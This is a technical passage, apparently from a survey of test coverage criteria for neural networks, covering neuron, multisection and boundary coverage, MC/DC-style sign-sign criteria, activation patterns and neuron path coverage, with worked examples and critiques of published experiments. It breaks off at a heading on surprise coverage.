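As an example, we take the five inputs x1 to x5 as the training data and test the network on the new input (0.1, 0.9) with k = 2.

| Neuron | Range on the training data | Output on (0.1, 0.9) | Objective satisfied |
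|---|---|---|---|
| $n_{2,1}$ | 0 to 1 | 1.3 | above the range |
| $n_{2,2}$ | 0 to 2 | 0 | lower half |
| $n_{2,3}$ | 0 to 1 | 0.8 | upper half |
| $n_{3,1}$ | 0 to 3 | 3.4 | above the range |
| $n_{3,2}$ | 0 to 12 | 0 | lower half |
| $n_{3,3}$ | 0 to 8 | 5.9 | upper half |

The test reaches 4 of 12 sections, so its 2-multisection coverage is 33%. Its boundary coverage is 2/12 and its strong activation coverage is 2/6. No test can make any of these neurons output a value below its range, because a ReLU output is never negative and every range starts at 0. The suite {x1, x2, x3, x4, x5} has a strong activation coverage of 0, because it contains only training inputs, which cannot exceed the maximum over the training data.

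Coverage based on ranges is the same for equivalent weights. If a neuron's outputs double, so do $\text{low}_n$, $\text{high}_n$ and the section borders, and every test stays in the same section. Top-k coverage can change between equivalent weights because it compares neurons with one another. On x5, $n_{2,1}$ is the most active neuron in layer 2 with an output of 0.3, ahead of $n_{2,2}$ with 0.2. Doubling the incoming weights of $n_{2,2}$ and halving its outgoing weights makes $n_{2,2}$ the most active. The definition of top-k coverage also doesn't specify how to handle ties. On x1, $n_{2,1}$ and $n_{2,3}$ both have an output of 1, so for k = 1 either one or both could count.

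A drawback of using ranges is that the objectives depend on the training data X as well as on the network 𝒩, so the function that produces them is written O(𝒩, X). A single unusual picture can change the objectives. In the table, the range of $n_{3,2}$ extends to 12 because of x2 and would otherwise end at 2.1. The neuron's outputs for four of the five training inputs lie in the lower half of the range, yet both halves have the same weight in the coverage degree. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing* (2021) argues for this reason that a criterion should take the density of a neuron's outputs into account.

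### Counting sections or counting neurons

Sun and colleagues restate these criteria in *Testing Deep Neural Networks* with two changes. Their neuron boundary coverage considers only upper bounds, which makes it the same as Ma and colleagues' strong activation coverage. Their multisection coverage counts a neuron as covered only if the suite's tests reach all m sections. They describe the resulting degree as a simple adaptation of the usual fraction but do not give the formula. Their definition implies that it is the number of fully covered neurons divided by the number of hidden neurons.

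Counting sections and counting neurons can give very different coverage. Suppose the range of $n_{2,1}$, from 0 to 1, is divided into ten equal sections, and the tests are the nine inputs (0, 0.05), (0, 0.15) and so on up to (0, 0.85). On these inputs the output of $n_{2,1}$ equals the second coordinate, so the tests reach nine of the ten sections. Coverage for this neuron is 90% if the tester counts sections and 0% if the tester counts neurons. Adding (0, 0.95) raises both to 100%.

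For the whole example network with two sections per neuron, the two versions give the following degrees.

| Suite | Sections reached | Neurons fully covered |
|---|---|---|
| {x1} | 6/12 (50%) | 0/6 (0%) |
| {x2} | 6/12 (50%) | 0/6 (0%) |
| {x2, x3} | 9/12 (75%) | 3/6 (50%) |
| {x1, x2} | 11/12 (92%) | 5/6 (83%) |

The share of fully covered neurons is never higher than the share of covered sections, because each fully covered neuron contributes all its sections. The two measures can rank suites in opposite orders. In a network with six neurons and ten sections per neuron, a suite that reaches nine sections of every neuron covers 54 of the 60 sections (90%) but fully covers none of the six neurons. A suite that reaches all ten sections of one neuron and one section of each of the others covers 15 of the 60 sections (25%) but fully covers one of the six neurons.

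Counting neurons also violates diminishing returns. In the table, adding x2 to the empty suite gains nothing, but adding it to {x1} gains 5/6. The greedy method would have no basis for choosing the first test, since every choice gains nothing.

This happens because no single input can satisfy an objective that requires several sections. One could define each test case as a tuple of m inputs, but with 1,000 sections, each test case would contain 1,000 inputs.

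The earlier remedy, which makes each section an objective of its own, is simpler. The objective set is

$$\mathcal{R} = \{(n, i) : n \in N,\ 1 \le i \le k\}$$

and cov((n, i), x) holds if the output of n on x lies in the i-th section. The general coverage degree is then exactly the fraction that Ma and colleagues define, with k · |N| in the denominator, and the four properties proved earlier hold again. Later papers describe the criterion in this way too. In *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* the test conditions are the sections, and *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing* gives the coverage as the number of segments that the outputs reach.

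The same suites reach 100% under both versions. Sun and colleagues compare criteria only by whether full coverage under one implies full coverage under another, so their comparisons are the same under either version. The choice matters when a reported percentage is below 100.

### Coverage figures in the first experiments

Pei and colleagues compared code coverage and neuron coverage on three networks per task, using ten random test inputs per network and a threshold of 0.75.

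| Task | Code coverage | Neuron coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 100% | 32.7%, 33.1%, 25.7% |
| Photographs (ImageNet) | 100% | 1.5%, 1.1%, 0.3% |
| Steering a car | 100% | 2.5%, 3.1%, 3.9% |
| Malicious PDF files | 100% | 19.8%, 17.3%, 17.3% |
| Malicious Android apps | 100% | 16.8%, 10%, 28.6% |

The 10,000 MNIST test images activated 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% of the neurons in the three digit classifiers. In the smallest, LeNet-1, ten images activated 17 of the 52 neurons, and the other 9,990 activated 13 more. The full test set for the PDF detectors activated 100% of their neurons.

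They conclude that neuron coverage is a significantly better measure of thoroughness than code coverage. The figures show that code coverage is useless here, because it is 100% whatever the tester does, but not that neuron coverage measures thoroughness. Any list of objectives that ten inputs cannot satisfy would also give low percentages. The percentages also depend heavily on the threshold. Sun and colleagues, whose rule corresponds to a threshold of 0, remark that a few inputs from the training data can reach 100%.

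The DeepXplore generator, which deliberately raises neuron coverage, covered on average 34.4% more neurons than random selection and 33.2% more than adversarial examples for the same number of tests. Pei and colleagues also report 100% neuron coverage for every network. For the digit classifiers, this took about seven seconds and nine starting images. However, they excluded fully connected layers from that count because some neurons in those layers of the image networks were very hard to activate. The 100% is therefore measured over fewer objectives than the 57.7%.

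In another experiment, they ran the generator with and without the coverage goal as it searched for digits on which the networks disagreed. In three runs, the goal raised neuron coverage by only 1.1 to 1.3 percentage points. The average distance between a generated image and its starting image grew by 7% to 30%, while the number of disagreements fell by 10% to 14%. This distance measures how far each image moved from its starting point, not how much the generated images differed from one another, so the increase doesn't establish the greater diversity that they infer from it.

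Ma and colleagues measured their criteria on three digit classifiers with the 10,000 MNIST test images and on two photograph classifiers with 5,000 images from ImageNet.

| Network | 1,000 sections | 10,000 sections | Boundary | Strong activation | Top-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-1 | 64.5% | 37.3% | 43.3% | 38.5% | 61.5% |
| LeNet-4 | 70.4% | 39.7% | 9.1% | 13.5% | 62.2% |
| LeNet-5 | 68.5% | 37.2% | 8.6% | 14.9% | 49.3% |
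| VGG-19 | 32.2% | 13.5% | 2.8% | 4.6% | 58.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 43.0% | 22.8% | 4.1% | 4.7% | 26.8% |

Part of the gap between the digit and photograph networks comes from the number of images. Each image puts a neuron in at most one section, so 5,000 images can cover at most 50% of 10,000 sections, and this limit applies to the figures of 13.5% and 22.8%. If the tester instead counted only fully covered neurons, every neuron whose output varies would contribute 0 to the degree.

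LeNet-4 has 148 neurons, and its boundary percentages correspond to 20 neurons above their range and 7 below it. Ma and colleagues suggest that ReLU makes low values harder to reach because it replaces every negative value with 0. LeNet-1 is the exception, with 20 neurons above and 25 below.

They then added adversarial examples to the test images and measured coverage again. On LeNet-4, examples from the JSMA attack raised strong activation coverage from 13.5% to 27.7% and 10,000-section coverage from 39.7% to 52.3%. DeepXplore's neuron coverage hardly changed at any of four thresholds between 0 and 0.75. Ma and colleagues infer that their criteria capture a difference between ordinary and adversarial inputs that neuron coverage misses.

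The comparison has a weakness, because the enlarged suites had twice as many images, and adding tests can never lower these degrees. A fair control would have added 10,000 ordinary images. However, the number of images cannot fully explain the result, because another attack, CW, added just as many images to LeNet-4 and left strong activation coverage at 13.5%. Ma and colleagues caution that higher coverage need not reveal new defects, and later critical studies of neuron coverage took this reservation much further. The criteria are still in use, and *Unraveling the Efficacy of Neuron Coverage Criteria on Testing Large Language Models* (2026) reviews them to select some for an evaluation on language models.

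## Objectives that need two inputs: the counterpart of MC/DC

The criteria on single neurons measure how strongly a neuron responds to an input, but not whether its response affects the next layer. Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) checks something similar in programs, whether each part of a logical expression can change the result. Sun and colleagues adapted it to networks in *Testing Deep Neural Networks*. Their objectives compare two inputs, because one run of a network cannot show what would have happened if a neuron had responded differently.

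### MC/DC for programs

A *decision* is a whole logical expression, such as the one in an if-statement. Its *conditions* are the parts that contain no "and", "or" or "not". Sun and colleagues use the decision

$$((a > 3) \lor (b = 0)) \land (c \neq 4)$$

where ∨ means "or" and ∧ means "and". They give four tests as combinations of true and false, to which the table adds suitable values of a, b and c.

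| Test | a, b, c | a > 3 | b = 0 | c ≠ 4 | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 0, 4 | false | true | false | false |
| 2 | 5, 1, 0 | true | false | true | true |
| 3 | 0, 1, 0 | false | false | true | false |
| 4 | 0, 0, 0 | false | true | true | true |

Tests 1 and 2 already make each condition, and the decision itself, both true and false. However, they would have the same outcomes if the programmer had written only c ≠ 4 and forgotten the rest. MC/DC therefore also requires the tests to show that each condition *independently affects* the decision. For this the tester needs two tests that differ in that condition alone and have different outcomes:

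- For a > 3, tests 2 and 3.
- For b = 0, tests 3 and 4.
- For c ≠ 4, tests 1 and 4.

With the incomplete expression, test 3 would come out true instead of false.

*A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001) states that MC/DC generally needs at least n + 1 tests for a decision with n conditions. Testing every combination of conditions takes 2ⁿ tests. For three conditions, MC/DC therefore needs at least 4 tests, compared with 8 for every combination. For 36 conditions, the minimum for MC/DC is 37 tests, while testing every combination takes about 69 billion, or about 22 years at 100 tests per second. Decisions that large are rare, but two of the logical expressions in the software of five airborne systems from 1995 had 36 or more conditions, while about 81% had only one.

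DO-178B, the guidance for airborne software in use at the time of the tutorial, sets coverage objectives according to how critical the software is. Statement coverage applies to levels A to C, coverage of both outcomes of every decision to levels A and B, and MC/DC to level A only. Its successor, DO-178C, also includes MC/DC. The US aviation regulator's circular, the FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), recognises DO-178C as one acceptable way to comply with the airworthiness regulations, but not the only one. The European regulator takes the same position in EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* (2017), and adds that an alternative must ensure an equivalent level of safety. Hayhurst and Veerhusen report in *A Practical Approach to Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* that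 many developers in a survey called the MC/DC requirement difficult to meet and exorbitantly expensive.

Chilenski and Miller, who worked for Boeing and Rockwell, wrote about MC/DC in *Applicability of modified condition/decision coverage to software testing* (1994), seven years before NASA published the tutorial. Sun and colleagues nevertheless credit NASA with developing MC/DC.

In avionics, testers derive tests from the software's requirements and then use coverage to find code the tests did not exercise. Hayhurst and colleagues insist that coverage is a measure and not a testing method, because tests written from the code cannot reveal that the programmer left out a requirement. Sun and colleagues' generators instead take an unmet objective from the network's structure and search for inputs that satisfy it. A high coverage degree on a generated suite therefore does not show, as it would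 in avionics, that tests derived from requirements exercised the structure.

### Neurons as conditions and decisions

Sun and colleagues treat a neuron as a decision and the neurons in the layer before it as its conditions, since their outputs determine its value. More generally, a decision or a condition can be a *feature*, which is any set of neurons in one layer. An objective is a pair (ψ, χ), where ψ is a condition feature in some layer k and χ is a decision feature in layer k+1.

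A Boolean condition can change only from true to false or back, but a neuron can change in many ways. Sun and colleagues distinguish changes of sign from changes of value. For two inputs y and z, they define

- sc(ψ, y, z): every neuron in ψ has different signs on y and z.
- nsc(ψ, y, z): every neuron in ψ has the same sign on y and z.
- vc(g, ψ, y, z): the *value function* g returns true for ψ, y and z.

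The first two are opposites for a single neuron but not for a larger feature. Between x2 = (0, −1) and x3 = (0.1, 0), $n_{2,1}$ changes sign and $n_{2,2}$ does not, so the feature {$n_{2,1}$, $n_{2,2}$} satisfies neither.

The tester chooses g to define a significant change. For a single neuron, g might require an absolute change of at least d, a ratio of the two values above d or below 1/d, or a value above d on the second input. For a larger feature, g might use a distance between the two lists of values. Sun and colleagues give an example that requires this distance to be *at most* d. Any input compared with itself would satisfy that condition, so a tester who wants a large change has to reverse the inequality.

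### The four criteria

Combining the two kinds of change in the two layers gives four criteria. In the table, $P_k$ is the set of all neurons in layer k, and the formulas omit the inputs y and z for brevity.

| Criterion | In layer k | In layer k+1 |
|---|---|---|
| Sign-sign (SS) | sc(ψ) and nsc($P_k \setminus \psi$) | sc(χ) |
| Value-sign (VS) | vc(g, ψ) and nsc($P_k$) | sc(χ) |
| Sign-value (SV) | sc(ψ) and nsc($P_k \setminus \psi$) | vc(g, χ) and nsc(χ) |
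| Value-value (VV) | vc(g₁, ψ) and nsc($P_k$) | vc(g₂, χ) and nsc(χ) |

SS coverage is the closest to MC/DC. For single neurons, the definition in its row is the one used earlier for the coverage degree. Under this definition, x2 and x3 satisfy the objectives ($n_{2,1}$, $n_{3,1}$) and ($n_{2,1}$, $n_{3,3}$).

The other criteria cover changes that SS coverage misses. VS coverage applies when a neuron in layer 3 changes sign although no neuron in layer 2 does. For example, $n_{3,3}$ goes from 8 to −0.5 between x1 = (0, 1) and x4 = (0.1, 0.1). Between x2 and x5 = (0.1, −0.1), only $n_{2,1}$ changes sign in layer 2, while $n_{3,2}$ stays active and falls from 12 to 2.1. If a factor of 5.7 counts as significant, these two inputs satisfy the SV objective ($n_{2,1}$, $n_{3,2}$). For VV coverage, Sun and colleagues compare x1 with (0.1, 0.5). All signs in layer 2 stay the same, and $n_{3,3}$ falls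 from 8 to 2.7, a factor of about 3. Sun and colleagues add SV and VV coverage, the two criteria with a value change in the decision, because a small change to a picture can have a large effect on the output, and the label depends directly on the values in the last hidden layer.

The result depends heavily on g. For SV coverage, Sun and colleagues required the decision neuron's value to at least double. For VV coverage they required a factor of at least 5, so their own VV example, with a factor of 3, would not have passed.

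An objective that uses the ratio of values before activation can also be satisfied by a change that has no effect. From x5 to x2, $n_{3,1}$ goes from −0.8 to −14, a factor of 17.5, so the SV objective ($n_{2,1}$, $n_{3,1}$) counts as satisfied. But $n_{3,1}$ is inactive on both inputs, so it outputs 0 each time. A value function that used the values after activation would avoid this.

The condition's value function also affects coverage. Suppose g requires an absolute change of at least 0.8. Between x1 and x4, $n_{2,1}$ changes by 0.5, $n_{2,2}$ by 1.8 and $n_{2,3}$ by 1, while $n_{3,2}$ and $n_{3,3}$ change sign. The two inputs then satisfy 2 · 2 = 4 of the 9 VS objectives on the hidden layers. Without any requirement on the condition's value, they satisfy 3 · 2 = 6, because the definition then treats all neurons of layer 2 alike. Sun and colleagues left g₁ unspecified in their VV experiments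 to save time, so a pair of inputs that satisfied one VV objective also satisfied those for every other condition of the same decision. They state no value function for VS coverage either.

Some earlier criteria are special cases. For example, SV coverage includes the upper objective of boundary coverage if g requires the decision neuron to exceed its highest value on the training data. Sun and colleagues tested this on VGG16, a large classifier of photographs, and found that reaching such values required substantial changes to the pictures. The average L∞ distance of the adversarial examples was 3.49, far more than for SS coverage.

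### Sign-sign coverage of the example network

Sun and colleagues illustrate individual objectives on the example network but do not compute a coverage degree for it. The calculations below are ours and use their weights. We count only the nine pairs of hidden neurons.

The degree of 2/9 for {x2, x3} depends on the rule that a neuron with the value 0 is active. The neuron $n_{2,2}$ has the value 0 on x3. If only positive values counted as active, $n_{2,2}$ would change sign together with $n_{2,1}$, and the two inputs would satisfy no SS objective. Replacing x3 with (0.1, −0.01) satisfies the same two objectives under either rule.

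The degree also depends on whether a test suite is defined as a set of inputs or a set of input pairs. As a set of inputs, {x2, x3, x5} has degree 2/9, because a tester may compare x2 with x3. If the test cases are instead the pairs (x2, x5) and (x5, x3), the degree is 0/9, although the suite still contains x2 and x3. Between x2 and x5, only $n_{2,1}$ changes sign in layer 2, but no neuron in layer 3 changes sign. Between x5 and x3, no neuron in layer 2 changes sign.

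Coverage does not have diminishing returns when a suite is a set of single inputs. Adding x3 to the empty suite satisfies no objectives, but adding it to {x2} satisfies two. If the test cases are pairs of inputs instead, each one satisfies a fixed group of objectives, so the earlier proof applies. Adding the pair (x2, x3) to the empty suite raises coverage by 2/9, and adding it to a larger suite never raises coverage by more than that. However, the pool of test cases to search is much larger.

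The suite {x1, x2, x3, x4, x5} also has degree 2/9. Four more inputs raise it to 9/9.

| Input | u in layer 2 | Signs in layer 2 | u in layer 3 | Signs in layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x6 = (1, 0.5) | 4.5, −1, −0.5 | + − − | 9, 13.5, −4.5 | + + − |
| x7 = (−1, 1) | −3, −2, 2 | − − + | 2, −10, 18 | + − + |
| x8 = (−1, −0.05) | −4.05, 0.1, 0.95 | − + + | 0.25, −4.15, 8.95 | + − + |
| x9 = (−1, −0.5) | −4.5, 1, 0.5 | − + + | −6.5, 3.5, 8.5 | − + + |

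Adding them in this order raises the degree from 2/9 to 6/9, then 7/9, 8/9 and 9/9. The nine inputs form 36 pairs. In 12 of these pairs, exactly one neuron in layer 2 changes sign, and in 6 of those 12, at least one neuron in layer 3 also changes sign.

| Inputs | The only sign change in layer 2 | Sign changes in layer 3 |
|---|---|---|
| x2, x3 | $n_{2,1}$ | $n_{3,1}$, $n_{3,3}$ |
| x4, x7 | $n_{2,1}$ | $n_{3,2}$, $n_{3,3}$ |
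| x5, x6 | $n_{2,2}$ | $n_{3,1}$, $n_{3,3}$ |
| x7, x9 | $n_{2,2}$ | $n_{3,1}$, $n_{3,2}$ |
| x2, x8 | $n_{2,3}$ | $n_{3,1}$, $n_{3,2}$ |
| x1, x6 | $n_{2,3}$ | $n_{3,2}$, $n_{3,3}$ |

Each of the six pairs satisfies an objective that no other pair satisfies, so removing any of the nine inputs lowers the degree. For example, x8 and x9 are the only inputs with the signs − + + in layer 2, but they differ in layer 3, and each is needed for one objective that the other cannot satisfy in its place.

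### The experiments on trained networks

In 2018 Sun and colleagues tested all four criteria on the ten MNIST classifiers mentioned earlier, which have three to five hidden layers. For each pair of neurons, their program started from an image in the dataset and fixed the signs that the objective required. Since fixed signs make the network linear, a standard solver can find the input with those signs that is closest to the image in L∞ distance. Each call took less than a second on average on a laptop. The table gives the range over the ten networks.

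| Criterion | Coverage | Adversarial share of test pairs |
|---|---|---|
| SS | 86.7% to 100% | 5.8% to 18.9% |
| VS | 99.1% to 100% | 5.0% to 15.8% |
| SV | 98.3% to 100% | 2.4% to 6.7% |
| VV | 93.9% to 100% | 4.5% to 21.1% |

The three networks with SS coverage below 90% all had five hidden layers, while every network with three hidden layers reached at least 99.7%. Within a network, pairs in later layers tended to be harder to cover, and most of the adversarial examples came from tests of the middle layers.

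The number of SS objectives grows with the product of the sizes of adjacent layers, so Sun and colleagues also tried a shorter list that kept only the ten conditions with the largest absolute weights for each decision neuron. For the network with hidden layers of 67, 22 and 63 neurons, this reduces the 2,860 pairs of hidden neurons to 850. Coverage and adversarial shares were similar to those for the full list.

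The experiments show that a generator can satisfy most of these objectives on small networks, and that some of the resulting pairs are adversarial. It is unclear how much the criteria contributed to finding those pairs, because the solver always looked for the closest suitable input. A search for close inputs without any SS objective might also have found adversarial examples, but Sun and colleagues do not report such a control.

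The journal version, *Structural Test Coverage Criteria for Deep Neural Networks* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2019), adds a comparison of two convolutional networks, one with 14,208 hidden neurons and the other with 1,536. SS coverage between selected feature maps was almost equal, at 99.7% and 100%. The failures were more informative, since 1.6% of the tests were adversarial for the larger network and 7.6% for the smaller one. The smaller network was also more vulnerable to a separate attack on the validation images.

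Sun and colleagues also measured the SS coverage of ordinary MNIST validation images, starting with the images of one digit and adding the other digits one at a time. Coverage rose roughly linearly but reached at most about 30% with all 10,000 images, probably because two ordinary images seldom differ in the sign of just one neuron in a layer. Sun and colleagues interpret the rise as evidence that SS coverage measures how varied the inputs are. But each new digit also added about 1,000 images, which alone could have raised coverage. Comparing equally large sets with different numbers of digits would have separated the two effects.

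### Whether a covered pair shows an independent effect

According to Sun and colleagues, SS coverage provides evidence that the condition's sign change independently affects the decision's sign. The corresponding inference is sound in MC/DC because a condition has only two values, so other conditions that keep their truth values cannot have changed the decision. But a neuron can keep its sign while its value changes, and an active neuron passes that change on, which could also affect the decision.

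Sun and colleagues' first worked example has this problem. Between x2 and x3, the output of $n_{2,1}$ rises from 0 to 0.4, but that of $n_{2,2}$ also falls from 2 to 0, while $n_{2,3}$ outputs 0 both times. We can separate the effects of the two changes by recalculating layer 3 with only one of them.

| Outputs of $n_{2,1}$ and $n_{2,2}$ | $u_{3,1}$ | $u_{3,3}$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 2, as on x2 | −14 | 8 |
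| 0.4 and 2, only $n_{2,1}$ changed | −13.2 | 7.6 |
| 0 and 0, only $n_{2,2}$ changed | 0 | 0 |
| 0.4 and 0, as on x3 | 0.8 | −0.4 |

The neuron $n_{2,2}$ contributes 14 of the total rise of 14.8 in $u_{3,1}$, and $n_{2,1}$ contributes only 0.8. Changing $n_{2,1}$ alone leaves $n_{3,1}$ inactive, whereas changing $n_{2,2}$ alone brings the value of $n_{3,1}$ to 0, which counts as active. The sign of $n_{3,1}$ would therefore change even if $n_{2,1}$ stayed the same. The evidence is better for $n_{3,3}$, because its sign changes only when both outputs change. Resetting $n_{2,1}$ to 0 from x3 is enough to make $n_{3,3}$ active again, but switching $n_{2,1}$ on from x2 does not change the sign of $n_{3,3}$.

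The two sign changes happen at different points. On a straight line from x2 to x3, $n_{2,1}$ becomes active about 71% of the way along and $n_{3,1}$ about 95% of the way. No neuron in layer 2 changes sign when $n_{3,1}$ does, which is the situation that VS coverage describes. This delay is typical of ReLU, because a neuron that has just become active outputs barely more than 0 and so has almost no influence.

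Moving the two inputs closer together does not solve this problem. Sun and colleagues minimise the distance between the inputs, and they say VS coverage requires all signs to stay the same in order to keep the overall change in the layer small. But all biases in the example network are 0, so dividing an input by 1,000 divides every neuron's value by 1,000 and changes no sign. The inputs (0, −0.001) and (0.0001, 0) are only 0.001 apart under L∞ and satisfy the same two SS objectives as x2 and x3, and the change is divided between $n_{2,1}$ and $n_{2,2}$ in the same proportions.

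Two inputs can also be far apart and still show an independent effect. The input (3, −1) is three times as far from x2 as x3 is. Between x2 and (3, −1), the output of $n_{2,1}$ changes from 0 to 11, while $n_{2,2}$ stays at 2 and $n_{2,3}$ stays at 0. In layer 3, $n_{3,1}$ changes from −14 to 8 and $n_{3,3}$ from 8 to −3. This pair satisfies the same two SS objectives, and this time $n_{2,1}$ is the only possible cause within layer 2.

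A stricter criterion could therefore require the other neurons in the layer to keep their outputs, not just their signs, but in wide layers there may be no pair of inputs that meets this requirement. One of the ten digit classifiers has a layer of 99 neurons that receives its values from a layer of 65. Each active neuron whose output must stay the same adds one linear equation that those 65 values must satisfy, and 65 independent equations determine all of the values, so none of them can change.

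Masking MC/DC, which certification authorities discuss in a paper appended to the tutorial by Hayhurst and colleagues, is a precedent for a weaker requirement. It allows other conditions to change as long as their changes cannot affect the decision. In the example with four tests, tests 1 and 2 would then show the effect of c ≠ 4 even though a > 3 and b = 0 both change between them, because the "or" that joins them stays true. For a network, the tester could let the other neurons change and then recalculate the decision neuron with only the condition's output exchanged, as in the table above. The objective would count as satisfied only if the decision neuron's sign still changed. With x2 as the starting point, x3 would then satisfy neither of its two objectives and (3, −1) would satisfy both.

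## Objectives on activation patterns, layers, input regions and token sequences

The nine inputs that satisfy every sign-sign objective of the example network leave part of its behaviour untested, because each objective covers a change in only two neurons. Other criteria use larger units, such as the signs of all neurons in the network, the values of a layer, or a region of the input space. For networks that process text, the tester must also decide what counts as one test case.

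### Activation patterns

Path coverage requires tests that follow every route through a program. Its closest counterpart for a ReLU network uses activation patterns as test objectives. Each test case is a single input and satisfies exactly one objective, the pattern it produces. A network with N hidden neurons has 2ᴺ conceivable patterns, so the example network has 64.

Only some of the 64 patterns can occur. On an input (a, b), the neurons of layer 2 have the values 4a + b, −2b and b − a before activation. Each value is 0 along a line through the origin, and the three lines cut the plane into six cones. Each cone has a different combination of signs for the three values.

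| Signs in layer 2 | Inputs (a, b) | Examples | Signs in layer 3 within the cone |
|---|---|---|---|
| + − − | 0 < b < a | x6 | + + − |
| + − + | b > 0, b ≥ a, 4a + b ≥ 0 | x1, x4 | + + −, + + +, + − + |
| − − + | b > 0, 4a + b < 0 | x7 | + − + |
| − + + | a ≤ b ≤ 0, 4a + b < 0 | x8, x9 | + − +, − − +, − + + |
| − + − | b < a, 4a + b < 0 | x2 | − + + |
| + + − | b ≤ 0, b < a, 4a + b ≥ 0 | x3, x5 | − + +, + + +, + + − |

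The pattern + + + occurs in layer 2 only at the origin. The pattern − − − never occurs, because it requires 0 < b < a, which makes 4a + b positive. In three of the cones, neurons of layer 3 change sign inside the cone, so the whole network has 1 + 3 + 1 + 3 + 1 + 3 = 12 patterns that fill a cone. With the origin, 13 patterns occur and 51 do not, so dividing by 64 would limit every suite's coverage to about 20%.

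The nine inputs x1 to x9 have nine different patterns. The inputs (1, 3), (−1, −0.2) and (1, −0.47) add the three missing cones. The cone containing (1, −0.47) is only 2.6 degrees wide, so an input in a random direction would fall into it less than 1% of the time. If the input space is limited to coordinates between 0 and 1, only six patterns remain, one of them on an edge of the square and one at the origin.

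Huang and colleagues define a criterion of this kind under the name *safety coverage*. Its objectives are "hyper-rectangles", each of which contains inputs with the same signs, and a test satisfies an objective if it lies inside. But a hyper-rectangle is a box with sides parallel to the axes, and the cones in the table are not boxes. In a ReLU network, the set of inputs with one pattern is a convex polyhedron, because each sign amounts to one linear inequality once the signs of the earlier layers are fixed. The pattern of x1, + − + in both layers, gives six inequalities, two of which imply the rest:

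$$17a - 2b < 0, \qquad 4a + b \ge 0$$

The word "hyper-rectangle" does fit a method by Wicker and colleagues, described in the same place in the survey, which cuts the input space into boxes and generates one test per box. A box can contain several patterns, as the unit square does, so one test per box may not cover them all. The boxes are meant to let a single test settle the label of a whole box. This works when the largest output at the box's centre exceeds the others by more than cs, where s is the side of the box and c is a Lipschitz constant of the network under the L∞ distance. If all the boxes are small enough for this, testing becomes an exhaustive search with a provable result, but even splitting each pixel's range in two gives 2⁷⁸⁴ boxes for an MNIST image, or about 10²³⁶.

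The number of activation patterns poses a similar problem. The table compares several kinds of objective for the digit classifier with hidden layers of 67, 22 and 63 neurons.

| Objective | Number |
|---|---|
| One neuron | 152 |
| Two neurons in adjacent hidden layers | 2,860 |
| Two neurons in one hidden layer and one in the next | 63,195 |
| The most active neuron in each hidden layer, taken together | 92,862 |
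| Activation pattern | 2¹⁵² ≈ 5.7 · 10⁴⁵ |

Many of the patterns may be reachable, since this network has far more inputs than neurons in its first hidden layer. If the incoming weight vectors of that layer's 67 neurons are linearly independent and pixels may take any value, all 2⁶⁷ sign patterns of the layer can occur. The 10,000 MNIST test images can satisfy at most 10,000 objectives, so their coverage degree would be practically 0. A plain count of different patterns would be easier to read. Ma and colleagues use such a count for their top-k neuron patterns, which record the k most active neurons of each layer instead of the signs of all neurons.

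### Triplets and critical paths

Sekhon and Fleming (2019), in *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning*, use the triplets in the table's third row. The tests should produce all four combinations of active and inactive for every two neurons in a triplet. This covers interactions within a layer, which neuron coverage does not, without requiring whole activation patterns.

The example network has nine triplets, which contain 12 different pairs of neurons and so 48 combinations. The inputs x1 to x9 produce 45 of them, and the other three are impossible. For example, the weights into $n_{3,3}$ are −1, 4 and 9, so $n_{3,3}$ cannot be negative when $n_{2,1}$ is inactive. Each impossible combination leaves one pair and two triplets incomplete. The coverage degree is therefore 45/48 (94%) if the tester counts combinations, 9/12 (75%) for complete pairs and 3/9 (33%) for complete triplets. The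 definition that Sekhon and Fleming adopt counts a pair only when all its combinations have occurred.

On three digit classifiers, ten random inputs achieved an average of 8.9% coverage under their criterion and 30.5% neuron coverage. After 550 generated inputs, these rose to 31% and 98.5%. In LeNet-1, the smallest network, two inputs were enough for full neuron coverage, but most tests activated every neuron, so combinations with an inactive neuron remained uncovered. LeNet-5 has 651,720 triplets, and updating the coverage took about two seconds on average.

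Xie, Li and colleagues (2022), in *NPC*, instead reduce the number of neurons by keeping only those that contribute most to a decision. They construct *neuron path coverage* in three steps.

1. Take the output value of the predicted class and divide it among the neurons of each layer, from the last layer back to the first, according to their contribution. The shares in each layer add up to the output value, and some may be negative.
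2. In each layer, select the neurons with the largest positive shares until their sum exceeds a fraction α of the output value. These selections form the input's *critical decision path*.
3. Do this for all training inputs. Sort the paths of each predicted class into k clusters, and merge each cluster into one *abstract path* by keeping the neurons that occur in more than a fraction β of its paths.

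For example, suppose the output value is 10 and the shares in one layer are 5, 3, 2, 1 and −1. The path contains the first two neurons with α = 0.7 and the first three with α = 0.9. To check that the selected neurons matter, Xie and colleagues set those neurons' outputs to 0, which changed the prediction for 98.9% of inputs on average.

One might expect each abstract path to be an objective. The criterion actually counts degrees of similarity. For a test input x, the tester takes every abstract path of the predicted class and computes, layer by layer, the number of neurons it shares with the path of x divided by the number that occur in either. If the abstract path has the neurons A, B, C and D in a layer and the path of x has B, C and E, the similarity is 2/5. The range from 0 to 1 is cut into m equal intervals, and each interval is an objective for each layer of each abstract path. With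 n classes and L layers, the number of objectives is

$$|\mathcal{R}| = n \cdot k \cdot L \cdot m$$

Ten classes, four clusters, five layers and 100 intervals give 20,000 objectives. One test satisfies at most 4 · 5 = 20 of them, all for its predicted class, so full coverage takes at least 1,000 tests. Many objectives may be impossible to satisfy, because the similarity is a ratio of two small whole numbers and has few possible values. The intervals as printed also exclude their lower ends, so a similarity of exactly 0 lies in none of them. An input whose critical neurons are all new to the class therefore does not increase coverage, although it is the kind of input that should.

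A second version compares neuron values instead of membership. It finds the training input in the cluster with the most similar path, measures the distance between the two inputs' values along the abstract path, and divides the range of distances up to a chosen bound into intervals. A feedforward network has a finite number of paths, because each path is a selection from finitely many neurons, but there are too many to list. Xie and colleagues justify the intervals by saying that the number of paths could be infinite, as in programs with loops.

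### Surprise coverage

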